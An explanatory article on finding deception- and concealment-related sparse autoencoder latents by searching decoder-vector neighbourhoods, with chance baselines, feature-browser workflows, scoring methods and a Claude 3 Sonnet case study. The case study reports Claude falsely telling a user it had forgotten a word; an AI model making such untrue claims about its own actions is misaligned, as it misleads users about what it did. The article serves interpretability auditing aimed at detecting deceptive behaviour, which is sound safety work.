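# Finding safety-relevant sparse autoencoder latents by searching near a known one in decoder space

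## Latents, decoder vectors and what makes two latents neighbours

A large language model turns text into long lists of unlabelled numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to break these numbers into parts, many of which match something a person can recognise, such as a city or a bug in a program. Each part is called a latent, though many papers call it a "feature". An SAE's full set of latents is its dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary's width, which ranges from under a thousand to tens of millions.

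People who audit models for harmful behaviour search these dictionaries for safety-relevant latents, meaning latents plausibly tied to something like deception or the pursuit of power. Finding one proves little by itself, because a model needs some internal representation of lying just to follow a story about a liar. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scaling Monosemanticity* against confusing knowledge of lies with actual lying. Auditors still have to find these latents before they can study them, and nobody can read through millions of latents. One shortcut is neighbourhood search, in which the auditor starts from a latent already known to be interesting, the seed latent, and inspects the latents geometrically closest to it. How useful this is depends on how "closest" is defined.

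### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it keeps a list of D numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to it. The values in the list at a given layer are called activations. D is 768 in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

A list of D numbers is also an arrow in D-dimensional space, and sparse autoencoders rest on the working hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in that space. At most D directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a model with more than D concepts must let some directions overlap, as Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). The overlap does limited damage as long as few concepts are active on the same token.

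A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those overlapping directions. In the form that Templeton and colleagues use, an encoder first computes how active each latent is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the results:

x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_N(x) d_N

Here x is the list of D activations and N is the width of the dictionary. The encoder vector eᵢ also has D entries, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The bias aᵢ shifts how large this sum must be before latent i becomes active. ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The output fᵢ(x) is the strength of latent i on this token, and for most latents it is exactly zero. The decoder vector dᵢ is the direction that latent i adds to the rebuilt activations x̂ when it is active, and b is a constant vector. If only latents 7 and 12 are active,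 at strengths 3 and 0.5, then x̂ is b + 3d₇ + 0.5d₁₂.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a sum of two terms small, averaged over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The double bars mean length. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises latent activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Other designs enforce sparsity directly. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 32,000 and 131,000 latents for Llama 3.1 8B and kept only the 50 or so strongest latents per token.

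Training leaves some latents dead, meaning that they are never active over a large sample of text. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of ten million tokens and found that about 65% of the latents in their largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were dead. A dead latent still has a decoder vector, so it can turn up in a list of neighbours with no example texts to inspect.

The other side effect is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, trained dictionaries of many widths on the same layer of GPT-2. The 768-latent dictionary had a single weekday latent, while the 49,152-latent dictionary had separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The direction of the single weekday latent was roughly the average of the separate latents' directions. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026),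 in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, attribute splitting to the pressure for sparsity. Splitting is the best reason to expect neighbourhood search to work, since latents that split from the same concept tend to point in similar directions.

### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

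cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors u = (1, 2, 2), v = (4, 2, 4) and w = (2, −2, 1) have lengths 3, 6 and 3. The dot product of u and v is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, so their cosine is 16 / (3 × 6) = 0.89. The greater length of v makes no difference, because the formula divides it out. The dot product of u and w is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so their cosine is 0. But v has a cosine of 8 / (6 × 3) = 0.44 with w, even though u and w are perpendicular. An auditor who moves from a seed to its neighbour, and then to that neighbour's neighbour, can therefore quickly end up far from the seed.

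Researchers commonly rescale every decoder vector to length 1, which makes the cosine of two vectors equal to their dot product. Searching all the latents for neighbours then takes one dot product per latent, followed by a sort. For 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, that is about 150 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second, and the search doesn't require running the language model.

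### Why the decoder vector

Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, and an auditor could compare latents by either. Bussmann and Leask use decoder vectors, following a suggestion from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Training shapes an encoder vector both to detect its own latent and to avoid interference from others, while the decoder vector defines what the latent does downstream.

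Two latents can have similar decoder vectors but very different encoder vectors. Suppose two latents in two dimensions have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8. To measure the first latent without picking up any of the second, its encoder vector must be perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6), so it points along (0.6, −0.8). Likewise, the second latent's encoder vector points along (0, 1). The cosine between the two encoder vectors is −0.8, so a search by encoder vector that started from one latent would rank the other near the bottom of the list.

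Trained encoders compromise between detection and interference, but they still show the effect. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that, in dictionaries for text embeddings, a latent's encoder and decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.57, and that the figure was lower for latents with close neighbours. Encoder vectors are therefore least reliable in the crowded regions that a neighbourhood search explores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also favours decoder vectors, on the ground that encoder vectors work as gates, which have to lie nearly perpendicular to typical activations to keep their latents off most of the time.

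The price is that a decoder vector carries no information about when its latent is active. Training can put a decoder vector in the right place while the matching encoder almost never switches the latent on, a failure that *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces to the encoder's selection step. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, make the gap exact. They compare decoder cosine with activation similarity:

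E[fᵢ fⱼ] / √(E[fᵢ²] E[fⱼ²])

E stands for the average over texts. Activation similarity is 1 when two latents' activations rise and fall in proportion, and 0 when the latents are never active on the same token. They prove that decoder cosine can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, or 0 while activation similarity is 1, even in a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations perfectly. They also consider the case where everything between the chosen layer and the output is linear. In that case, the similarity of two latents' effects on the output, averaged over texts, equals their activation similarity times the cosine of their decoder vectors after the later layers have transformed them. Two latents that are never active together therefore score zero on that measure, however close their decoder directions are.

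Latents with nearly identical decoder vectors can have little shared activity. Split latents are the natural example, since a Monday latent and a Tuesday latent are seldom active on the same token. This is partly useful to an auditor, because a search in decoder space can find latents that would be missed by running the seed latent's texts through the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), however, decoder similarity and shared activity agreed well at cosines above 0.5 for two small GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 latents (coefficient of determination 0.87). Dictionaries that small leave little room for splitting, so the agreement may not carry over to large ones.

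Closeness in decoder space is also a poor guide to which latents influence one another. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied triples of latents at one layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model. Each triple had a latent present before the layer, a latent in the layer's update and a latent in the result. In 38,125 triples, switching off the update latent strongly changed the resulting one. In 88.0% of those, neither of the two earlier latents had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the latent that changed. The share was 53.6% in a partial check on Google's Gemma 3 4B, so it depends heavily on the model or the selection of cases. A neighbourhood search finds latents that add vectors pointing in similar directions to the residual stream, and it can easily miss the ones that activate the seed latent.

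### Ways to search a dictionary

Most searches rely on labels, which are short descriptions of what a latent responds to, usually written by a language model. He and colleagues, for instance, gave GPT-4o the 20 texts on which a latent was most active and asked for a description. A label based on these texts can miss what the latent does when it is less active. He and colleagues also checked a sample of latents by hand and could not make sense of about 10% of them.

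Keyword search matches the auditor's words against the labels, either by exact text or by meaning. It takes seconds and needs no access to the model, but errors in the labels carry over to its results. For example, a search for "deception" will not find a latent for concealment whose label mentions only "spy novels".

Activation search runs chosen texts through the model and lists the latents they activate. The most active latents often reflect punctuation or particular words, so Templeton and colleagues used sets of texts. They kept latents that were active on all the relevant examples and dropped those that were also active on contrasting ones. The search can only find latents that the chosen texts activate.

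Attribution estimates how much an active latent contributes to the model producing one token over another. The auditor computes the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' scores with respect to the model's activations, takes the dot product of that gradient with the latent's decoder vector, and multiplies the result by how strongly the latent is active. In case studies by Templeton and colleagues, this estimate had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effect of switching latents off.

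Neighbourhood search starts from a seed latent and ranks the other latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors to the seed's. The auditor then inspects the top of the list. The ranking needs no labels or texts, but the auditor must first find a seed by one of the other routes.

Researchers commonly test a latent by steering, however they found it. They hold the latent at a chosen value while the model runs and observe how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began describing itself as the bridge.

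### What chance alone produces

Every latent has a nearest neighbour, even in a dictionary of random directions, so we need to know how high a cosine similarity chance alone would produce before treating two latents as related.

Suppose N directions point at random, evenly across a space of D dimensions. The cosine between any one of them and the seed averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√D. For D = 2,304, the size of the residual stream in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, that is 1/48, or about 0.02. Large values are very rare: the probability of a cosine above t is at most 2e^(−Dt²/2), by a bound for random vectors in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024). Ignoring the factor of 2, about N e^(−Dt²/2) of the N directions should exceed t, and the best match sits roughly where that number falls to one. Solving for t gives

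best match for one seed ≈ √(2 ln N / D)

With N = 65,536, the natural logarithm of N is 11.09 and the formula gives about 0.10. The formula slightly overestimates. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, it gives 0.16, while the exact distribution in *SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives about 0.15. The width N has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. Doubling it to 131,072 raises the result only from 0.098 to 0.101.

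Scanning the whole dictionary for close pairs means comparing about 2.1 billion pairs at this width, so far more of them can be close by chance. He and colleagues propose a stricter bound on cosine similarity for such scans, √(12 ln N / D), which is 0.24 here. The probability that any pair of random directions in the dictionary exceeds it is only about 2/N. The bound is deliberately loose. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) gives a limit formula that implies a typical closest pair of about 0.14 for these sizes. When He and colleagues simulated random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest pairs reached 0.09 and 0.10, against bounds of 0.174 and 0.186. The relevant figure for a search from a single seed is 0.10, though a cautious reader can use 0.24.

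| Baseline for N = 65,536 and D = 2,304 | Formula | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Best match of one seed | √(2 ln N / D) | about 0.10 |
| Typical closest pair in the dictionary | √(1 − e^(−4 ln N / D)) | about 0.14 |
| Strict bound for all pairs | √(12 ln N / D) | about 0.24 |

Both thresholds assume that decoder vectors are evenly spread, but real ones are not. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that they vary widely in a few dimensions and progressively less in the rest, with the spread falling off as a power law. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) also reports an uneven spread in dictionaries of 24,576 latents for GPT-2 Small. If the vectors vary mostly within 200 of the 2,304 dimensions, the one-seed formula gives about 0.33 instead of 0.10. A shared direction has a similar effect. If every unit-length decoder vector has a component of 0.5 along one common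 direction and is otherwise random, a typical pair has a cosine of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is above even the strict bound although the two latents have no special connection.

A cosine above chance shows that the dictionary has structure, but that structure may have little to do with what the auditor cares about. Shi and colleagues note that features that are often active together can end up with aligned directions, depending on the data and the training objective. For example, two latents might lie close together because both are active in courtroom dialogue, even though only one is related to lying. The other would be a superficial neighbour, which shares the seed's wording, format or topic but lacks the property the auditor is looking for. He and colleagues found that latents with high cosine similarity tended to have similar interpretations, but cautioned that cosine similarity does not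 directly measure shared meaning.

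## Running and scoring a search in a public feature browser

Auditors can run a neighbourhood search on published dictionaries without training anything. Feature browsers are websites that give each latent its own page, with labels, example texts and statistics. Neuronpedia, an open-source browser created by the engineer Johnny Lin, lets users search more than 50 million latents and other vectors, for models from GPT-2 Small to Google's Gemma 4. Its developers were still adding models and tools in the second half of 2026.

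The interpretability company Goodfire offered a competing service, with a `neighbors()` call that returned ten neighbours by default. Goodfire deprecated its demo and API in February 2026, according to a notice at the top of its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, so the call is no longer a good choice for auditors. They can still search some of the same dictionaries. Goodfire made two of them public in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and Neuronpedia added the larger one to its browser, with steering, according to its *Fall Update*.

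| Task | Neuronpedia (running) | Goodfire API (deprecated) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Search labels by meaning | `search()` |
| Activation search | Run custom text and list the top latents | `inspect()`, `contrast()` |
| Neighbourhood search | "Top Features by Cosine Similarity" panel, or a server call | `neighbors()`, LatentExplorer |
| Steering | Steer page or server call | Setting a latent's value in a model variant |

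The Goodfire service was a poor place to look for dangerous latents. Before launch, Goodfire removed latents associated with harmful content and malicious behaviour, and safety researchers had to ask for access to them. A neighbourhood search on a filtered dictionary doesn't show that any latents are missing, because the next-closest ones move up the list.

### Choosing and checking a seed

Latent 14515, in a dictionary of 16,384 latents for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, is one candidate seed for a search about deception. Neuronpedia shows two labels for it. The label from GPT-4o mini is "instances of dishonesty or lying", while the one from Claude Haiku 4.5 describes a response to the word "lying" or "lied" and to related deceptive behaviour. The difference matters because a latent for a word may have quite different neighbours from a latent for a kind of conduct.

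The auditor can settle this by testing the latent on a few new sentences. One could describe a dealer hiding a cracked engine block from a buyer, without using the word "lying", and another could describe a dog lying on a sofa. If the latent is active on the dog sentence and inactive on the dealer sentence, it mostly responds to the word "lying" rather than to deception. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that every latent's page has a box for this kind of test.

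The page also lists the tokens whose scores the latent raises most. For latent 14515, these include "lies", "lie", "lied", "lying", "liar" and the Spanish "mentira". The list comes from multiplying the decoder vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores, so a second latent with nearly the same decoder vector will raise the scores of nearly the same tokens. The closest neighbours of this seed are therefore likely to push the model towards talking about lying, and they may not include the latents for quietly leaving something out.

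The latent's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, is 0.54%. The sample was 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, so the latent was active on roughly 17,000 tokens, or one in 185. Words for lying are far less frequent than that in ordinary text, so much of the latent's activity must come from something else, probably at low strengths. The auditor should look at weak examples as well as the strongest ones before trusting either label.

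Whether a seed depends on one word or on a longer passage seems to carry over to its neighbours. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measured how strongly each token in a 128-token window influences a latent's activation at the end of the window. They turned these influences into shares pₜ that add up to 1, and then took the entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

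H is 0 bits when a single token accounts for all the influence, and 7 bits when all 128 tokens contribute equally. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for phrases about quality and suitability had an H of 1.50 bits. Its three nearest neighbours in decoder space had between 1.40 and 1.55 bits, while the three latents with the most similar labels had between 3.93 and 4.52. Across six seeds, the ten nearest neighbours of each also tended to have an H close to the seed's. Six seeds is a small sample, but the result suggests that an auditor interested in deceptive conduct should prefer a seed that needs a sentence or two of context, since a search from a single-word seed will tend to return more single-word latents.

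### Ranking the other latents

Neuronpedia's "Top Features by Cosine Similarity" panel does the ranking for the auditor. Its "Comparing With" line shows which dictionary it searches, which for latent 14515 is the latent's own. The panel may not cover every release. The page for a "deception, lying, dishonesty" latent in Gemma 3 27B has the panel's heading but lists no dictionary to compare with.

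A second route is to send a latent or any other vector to Neuronpedia's *Inference Server*, which returns the closest latents in the same dictionary. Auditors can also download the decoder vectors and compute the cosines for the whole dictionary themselves, which is the safest option for a long list.

Because the server call accepts any vector, an auditor with several good seeds can search from their average. Goodfire's tutorial notebook *Advanced Functionality* did this for groups of latents. Averaging favours latents that are moderately close to all the seeds over latents that are very close to one. Suppose two seeds are perpendicular. A latent with a cosine of 0.4 to both has a cosine of 0.8/√2 = 0.57 with their average, while a latent with a cosine of 0.5 to one seed and 0 to the other has only 0.5/√2 = 0.35. Averaging therefore helps more when the seeds are all aspects of deception than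 when they have little in common. The notebook combined five latents for "the assistant should" with five for "foreign languages", and most of the ten results it printed were about languages, nationalities or cultures. Only two concerned what the model itself should do or say, one about giving help with Python and the other about speaking or translating in a language other than English.

The auditor may also want to search a dictionary of another width for the same layer, where the seed's concept may have split into several latents. A high rank there doesn't guarantee that a latent has the same meaning as the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, one latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary for GPT-2 matched a latent in the 768-latent dictionary with a cosine of 0.99. Another, for the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart, and its nearest latents had cosines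 of only about 0.3. The highest cosine expected by chance among 768 random directions in 768 dimensions is about 0.13, so a latent can have a cosine more than twice the chance level and still have a different meaning.

Searching one layer can miss most of a model's latents on a subject. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists latents from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Twelve of these latents, with names such as "secret", "reveal" and "confidentiality and secrecy", come from nine different layers. A search of the layer 12 dictionary starting from its "secret" latent could not reach any of the other eleven. To find them, an auditor would need a new seed at each layer or would have to compare vectors across layers, where a cosine is harder to interpret.

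Next, the auditor drops the dead latents and replaces them with latents from further down the list. "Dead" means only that a latent was inactive on a particular sample of text. The sample for latent 14515 came from a general collection of web pages, books and code, where a latent that activates only when a chat assistant withholds something from a user could easily be inactive. The page for the Gemma 3 27B latent uses chat data, with 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. Goodfire found that dictionaries trained on non-chat text transferred less well to chat, and conjectured that many latents with a real effect on behaviour are active on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. An auditor should therefore run some relevant chat text through the model before discarding a very close neighbour as dead.

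### Reading the top of the list

Goodfire's notebook prints the neighbours of a real seed, a latent for whales in Llama 3 8B. This seed has little to do with deception, but the list shows what an auditor has to deal with. The last two columns below are judgements based only on the labels.

| Rank | Label, shortened | About animals? | About water or the sea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marine ecosystems and coral reefs | Yes | Yes |
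| 2 | Elephants | Yes | No |
| 3 | Naval warfare and ships | No | Yes |
| 4 | Swimming safety for children | No | Yes |
| 5 | Shipping terms in other languages | No | Yes |
| 6 | Watching wildlife outdoors | Yes | No |
| 7 | Violent natural events, often with water | No | Yes |
| 8 | The model starts giving substantive information | No | No |
| 9 | Seafood | No | Yes |
| 10 | Seas and oceans | No | Yes |

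The ten latents in this list are clearly not random, but none is about whales. Three are relevant if the auditor wants animals, and seven if the auditor wants anything to do with water. Because the choice of criterion more than doubles the number of hits, the auditor has to write the criterion down before seeing the list. With a secrecy seed, for example, the auditor should decide beforehand whether latents for passwords, surprise parties and medical confidentiality count.

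The eighth neighbour fits neither reading. Its label may be wrong, or it may be one of the latents that are close matches for many unrelated seeds. The notebook gives only labels, and these aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Goodfire reported that its labelling method worked poorly on many of the most influential latents, because these are often active on punctuation and special tokens. The labelling model described the token but missed what the latent encoded about the surrounding text. The auditor should therefore read examples for each neighbour, including those with weak activations, and work out what they have in common before looking at the label.

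Goodfire also used a stricter test of labels that auditors could borrow. It gave a language model one label and four examples, one from the labelled latent and three from latents with similar labels, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. An auditor can instead take the three wrong examples from the latent's neighbours in decoder space. If the model still reliably picks the right example, the neighbours are active on recognisably different texts. If it does no better than guessing, either the label is too vague or two of the neighbours are near-duplicates, which the auditor should count as one.

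Decoder neighbours and label neighbours can be almost entirely different latents. Lin and colleagues listed the three nearest of each kind for their six seeds. Across five of those seeds, the fifteen decoder neighbours and fifteen label neighbours had one latent in common. The shared latent came from a seed for people called Robert, whose decoder neighbours were a latent for smoking and health, a second latent for the name Robert, and a latent for the word "once". The second Robert latent is clearly useful, but a keyword search also finds it. When a decoder search overlaps little with a keyword search, it may have found new relevant latents, or the extra latents may be irrelevant.

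Each relevant neighbour can serve as a new seed, but the number of latents to read grows quickly. If each seed has 20 neighbours and 3 of them are relevant, three rounds mean reading up to 20 + 60 + 180 = 260 latents. The auditor should skip latents already read and stop when a round adds nothing relevant. They should also record each latent's cosine with the original seed, to notice when the search has drifted.

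### Testing the survivors

The auditor now has a short list of latents whose examples look right. To test them, the auditor writes new texts, some with the property and some that share only the topic or wording, and checks which texts activate each latent. For concealment, a matched pair might be two versions of an email to a client, one that mentions a missed deadline and one that avoids mentioning it. New texts are needed because a browser's examples come only from the text its operators ran, and a latent that looks like concealment on spy novels may be inactive on the email that omits the deadline.

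The last step is to test steering. Goodfire found that some latents steered reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It conjectured that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so changing one layer changes only part of the concept. A neighbour that fails to steer may therefore still be a good detector.

Goodfire also found "echo" latents, which are active on similar inputs. Strengthening a behaviour normally took only one latent, but preventing one often required pushing several to negative values at once. One possible reason is that the rest of the model makes up for the loss of a single latent. Neighbourhood search is therefore also useful when suppressing a deception latent changes nothing, because its close neighbours are the obvious latents to suppress along with it. An auditor who tested only the seed might wrongly conclude that it has no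 role in the behaviour.

Steering results also need to be compared with chance, because a strong enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* reports the proportion of prompts on which steering changed deception-related behaviour in each way, with empirical p-values. A simple version for a small audit is to steer with a few random latents at matched strength and keep only the neighbours that clearly affect deception more than the random latents do.

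### Why a map is no substitute for the list

Many tools draw latents as points on a map, so readers may be tempted to look up the seed and take the points around it. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) maps 16,384 latents from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, and there is also a published map of Claude 3 Sonnet's latents. The Gemma map uses UMAP, an algorithm that links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges all the points in two dimensions so that linked points stay close together.

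Two dimensions don't have enough room to do this faithfully. Suppose twenty latents each have a cosine of 0.5 with the seed and otherwise have nothing in common. Any two of them then have a cosine of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with each other. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is

distance = √(2 − 2 cos)

so each of the twenty is at a distance of 1 from the seed and 1.22 from all the others. A space with thousands of dimensions holds this arrangement easily. On a flat map, only four points fit around the seed at a distance of 1 while staying 1.22 apart. The algorithm has to put the other sixteen too far from the seed or too close to one another, and the reader can't tell which ones it has misplaced.

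Principal component analysis (PCA) fails more predictably. It keeps the directions along which the points vary most and discards the rest. Discarding a direction can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so PCA can put unrelated latents side by side but cannot move two close latents further apart. For instance, the vectors (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) have a cosine of −0.28, but dropping the third coordinate makes them identical.

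LatentExplorer, a plotting tool in Goodfire's software, fetched the seed's 100 nearest neighbours first and used PCA only to display them, with three dimensions for position and a fourth for colour. PCA therefore didn't affect which latents appeared, but it made the spacing between them unreliable. Clicking any point made it the new seed. The tool depended on the deprecated API, but an auditor can rebuild it from open decoder vectors.

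*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the distortion in which two Gemma 2 2B latents about music albums were each other's true nearest neighbours, but UMAP misrepresented how close they were. The paper's tool adds a graph in which each node represents a small ball of nearby latents and a line joins two balls that share a latent. The graph keeps local groups together better than UMAP does.

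Even on a more faithful map, nearby latents may not be related in the way the auditor wants. When Yan and colleagues looked up "fox", they kept getting latents about Fox News, with a wolf latent as the nearest neighbour. For a neighbourhood search, the auditor needs only the sorted list of full cosines. A map is more useful for getting a first impression of the dictionary.

### Precision at k and added yield

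Two scores capture most of what an auditor wants to know about a list of k neighbours. Precision at k is the share of the list that is relevant:

precision at k = relevant neighbours / k

Added yield is the share that is relevant and that the other two routes missed:

added yield = relevant neighbours found by neither keyword nor activation search / k

In an invented example, an auditor reads 20 neighbours of a secrecy latent and judges 9 relevant. Keyword search had already found 5 of the 9, and activation search had found 3, 1 of which keyword search had also found. The two searches had together found 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, which leaves 2 new latents. Precision at 20 is 9/20, or 45%, and added yield is 2/20, or 10%.

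A list can have a precision of 90% and an added yield of zero, which makes it accurate but useless to anyone who has already run the other searches. It would still be valuable for a dictionary without labels, where keyword search isn't possible. In the invented example, the auditor reads ten neighbours for every new latent. Whether that is a good use of time depends on what the auditor would have found in the next ten keyword results.

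Estimates from small lists are also imprecise. If the 20 neighbours were a random sample, the 95% intervals would be about 26% to 66% for precision (9 hits) and about 3% to 30% for added yield (2 new latents). But the neighbours all come from one seed, so they are not a random sample, and another deception seed might do much better or worse. An auditor learns far more from several seeds, chosen before anyone looks at their neighbours, than from a longer list from one seed.

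Added yield is especially easy to inflate. If the auditor reads 20 neighbours but only the first 5 keyword results, latents ranked sixth and seventh in the keyword results can be counted as finds that only neighbourhood search made. The auditor should put equal reading effort into each route, such as 20 latents or one hour, and also count the time it took to find the seed.

Judges also need to be blind to where a latent came from. Someone who knows that a latent is the seed's closest neighbour will tend to find a connection, and a theme as broad as secrecy nearly always allows one. At least two people should therefore apply the written criterion to the example texts, with the latents from all three routes shuffled together and their cosines, ranks and labels hidden.

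The shuffled pile should also include randomly drawn live latents. If the judges call 1 in 20 random latents relevant, a precision of 45% is nine times the background rate. If they call 8 in 20 relevant, the criterion is too loose, and 45% is barely above the background rate. With no hits among 20 random latents, the true background rate could still be as high as 14%, so it helps to draw more random latents than neighbours.

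## The neighbourhood of an inner-conflict latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

Neighbourhood search became widely known through a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, which Templeton and colleagues published in May 2024. Two team members, Adam Pearce and Hoagy Cunningham, had developed the use of nearest decoder vectors to find related latents, and the paper describes the neighbourhoods of three seed latents. One seed was a latent for inner conflict, which also appeared in an experiment where the model told a user something false. Its neighbours are therefore a good place to check whether searching from a safety-relevant latent leads to others that an auditor could use.

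### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The inner-conflict latent is 1M/284095, which is number 284,095 in the smallest of the three dictionaries. All three describe the same activations, so their decoder vectors lie in the same space, and the paper uses all three when it explores neighbourhoods.

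Dead latents make the largest dictionary slower to search. If they were spread evenly among the live ones, an auditor would have to check about the nearest 57 latents to find 20 live neighbours, compared with 20 or 21 in the smallest dictionary. The paper doesn't give the dead latents' positions, so they may not be spread evenly.

The dictionaries also miss some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the 34M dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how often it appeared. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept that appeared about once per N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. This frequency was roughly one token in a million for the smallest dictionary and one in 12 million for the largest.

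If abstract concepts follow the same rule, these dictionaries may lack some of the latents an auditor would most like to find, and a neighbourhood search couldn't return them. For example, web text rarely describes an assistant pretending to have carried out an impossible request, and the text used to train the dictionaries contained no conversations in Claude's chat format.

### A latent active before a false claim

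The experiment began with a prompt that reliably produced an untrue answer. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude replied that it had, although a transformer (the kind of network behind Claude) cannot erase earlier text from a conversation.

They then looked at which latents were active immediately before Claude's final reply and noticed 1M/284095. The text that activates it most strongly is ordinary writing about people who can't make up their minds. One man is in "a terrible quandary", another person is "so torn", and a third feels conflicted about an arbitration clause.

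To see whether the latent affected the answer, the researchers forced it to twice the highest value they had observed in the training text. Their method splits the activations into the part that the dictionary rebuilds and the part that it misses, changes one latent in the first part, and adds the second part back unaltered. The result is the same as adding a multiple of the latent's decoder vector:

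x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Here x′ is the new list of activations and c is the chosen value. If a latent's maximum is 10 and its current value is 3, then c is 20 and 17dᵢ is added to the model's activations. With this change, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Forcing another latent, 1M/560566, which represents openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

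This is decent evidence that the inner-conflict direction can influence whether Claude admits the truth, but it comes from one prompt, and the paper reports no comparison with unrelated latents pushed equally hard. It also doesn't show how much of the effect comes from this latent rather than its neighbours. If a neighbour's decoder vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the seed's, the push of 17 along the seed includes a push of 8.5 along the neighbour. Templeton and colleagues usually had to force latents beyond their normal range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because several related latents would normally be active together, while they were changing only one.

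Some readers doubted that the forgetting prompt had much to do with deception. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), found it strange to treat Claude's reply as something to correct, since a user who asks a model to forget a word arguably wants it to play along. Mowshowitz came to think the reply was dishonest, but only in the sense of keeping up a social fiction. I think that is about right. It limits what an auditor can learn from the seed, because a latent that is active when Claude plays along with a harmless request may be inactive when a model conceals something important.

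Finding the latent was still useful. Templeton and colleagues point out that they might not have predicted that an internal-conflict latent would be active here, and an auditor matching labels against "lying" or "deception" would have had little reason to examine it. But activation search found this seed latent before anyone needed to look at its neighbours.

### What lies around the seed

Different parts of the inner-conflict neighbourhood have different themes, but they don't form neat clusters. One region is about balancing trade-offs, and it is near another about opposing principles and legal conflict. Both are fairly far from a region about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt. These distances are only a rough guide, because a two-dimensional map distorts decoder space.

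Anthropic's announcement of the paper named neighbouring latents related to relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and logical inconsistencies, as well as one for the phrase "catch-22". *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated Anthropic information sheet, adds two labels from the same map, "hesitation detection" and "competing tradeoffs".

These latents all have some connection with being pulled in two directions, but their subjects vary widely. A breakup and a conflict between legal principles share few words, so the search does more than match vocabulary. Anthropic suggested that this kind of organisation might explain why Claude is good at analogies. It can also be a nuisance for an auditor, because a latent may resemble the seed abstractly but have no bearing on the behaviour under investigation.

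The neighbourhood of an immunology latent, 1M/533737, is tidier, and an expert could check most of its groupings against a textbook. One cluster covers weakened immune systems and the diseases that cause them. Latents in one direction from this cluster cover colds, flu and other specific illnesses, then immune responses, and then the organs involved. Latents in another direction cover microscopic parts of the immune system, such as antibodies, and then techniques such as vaccination.

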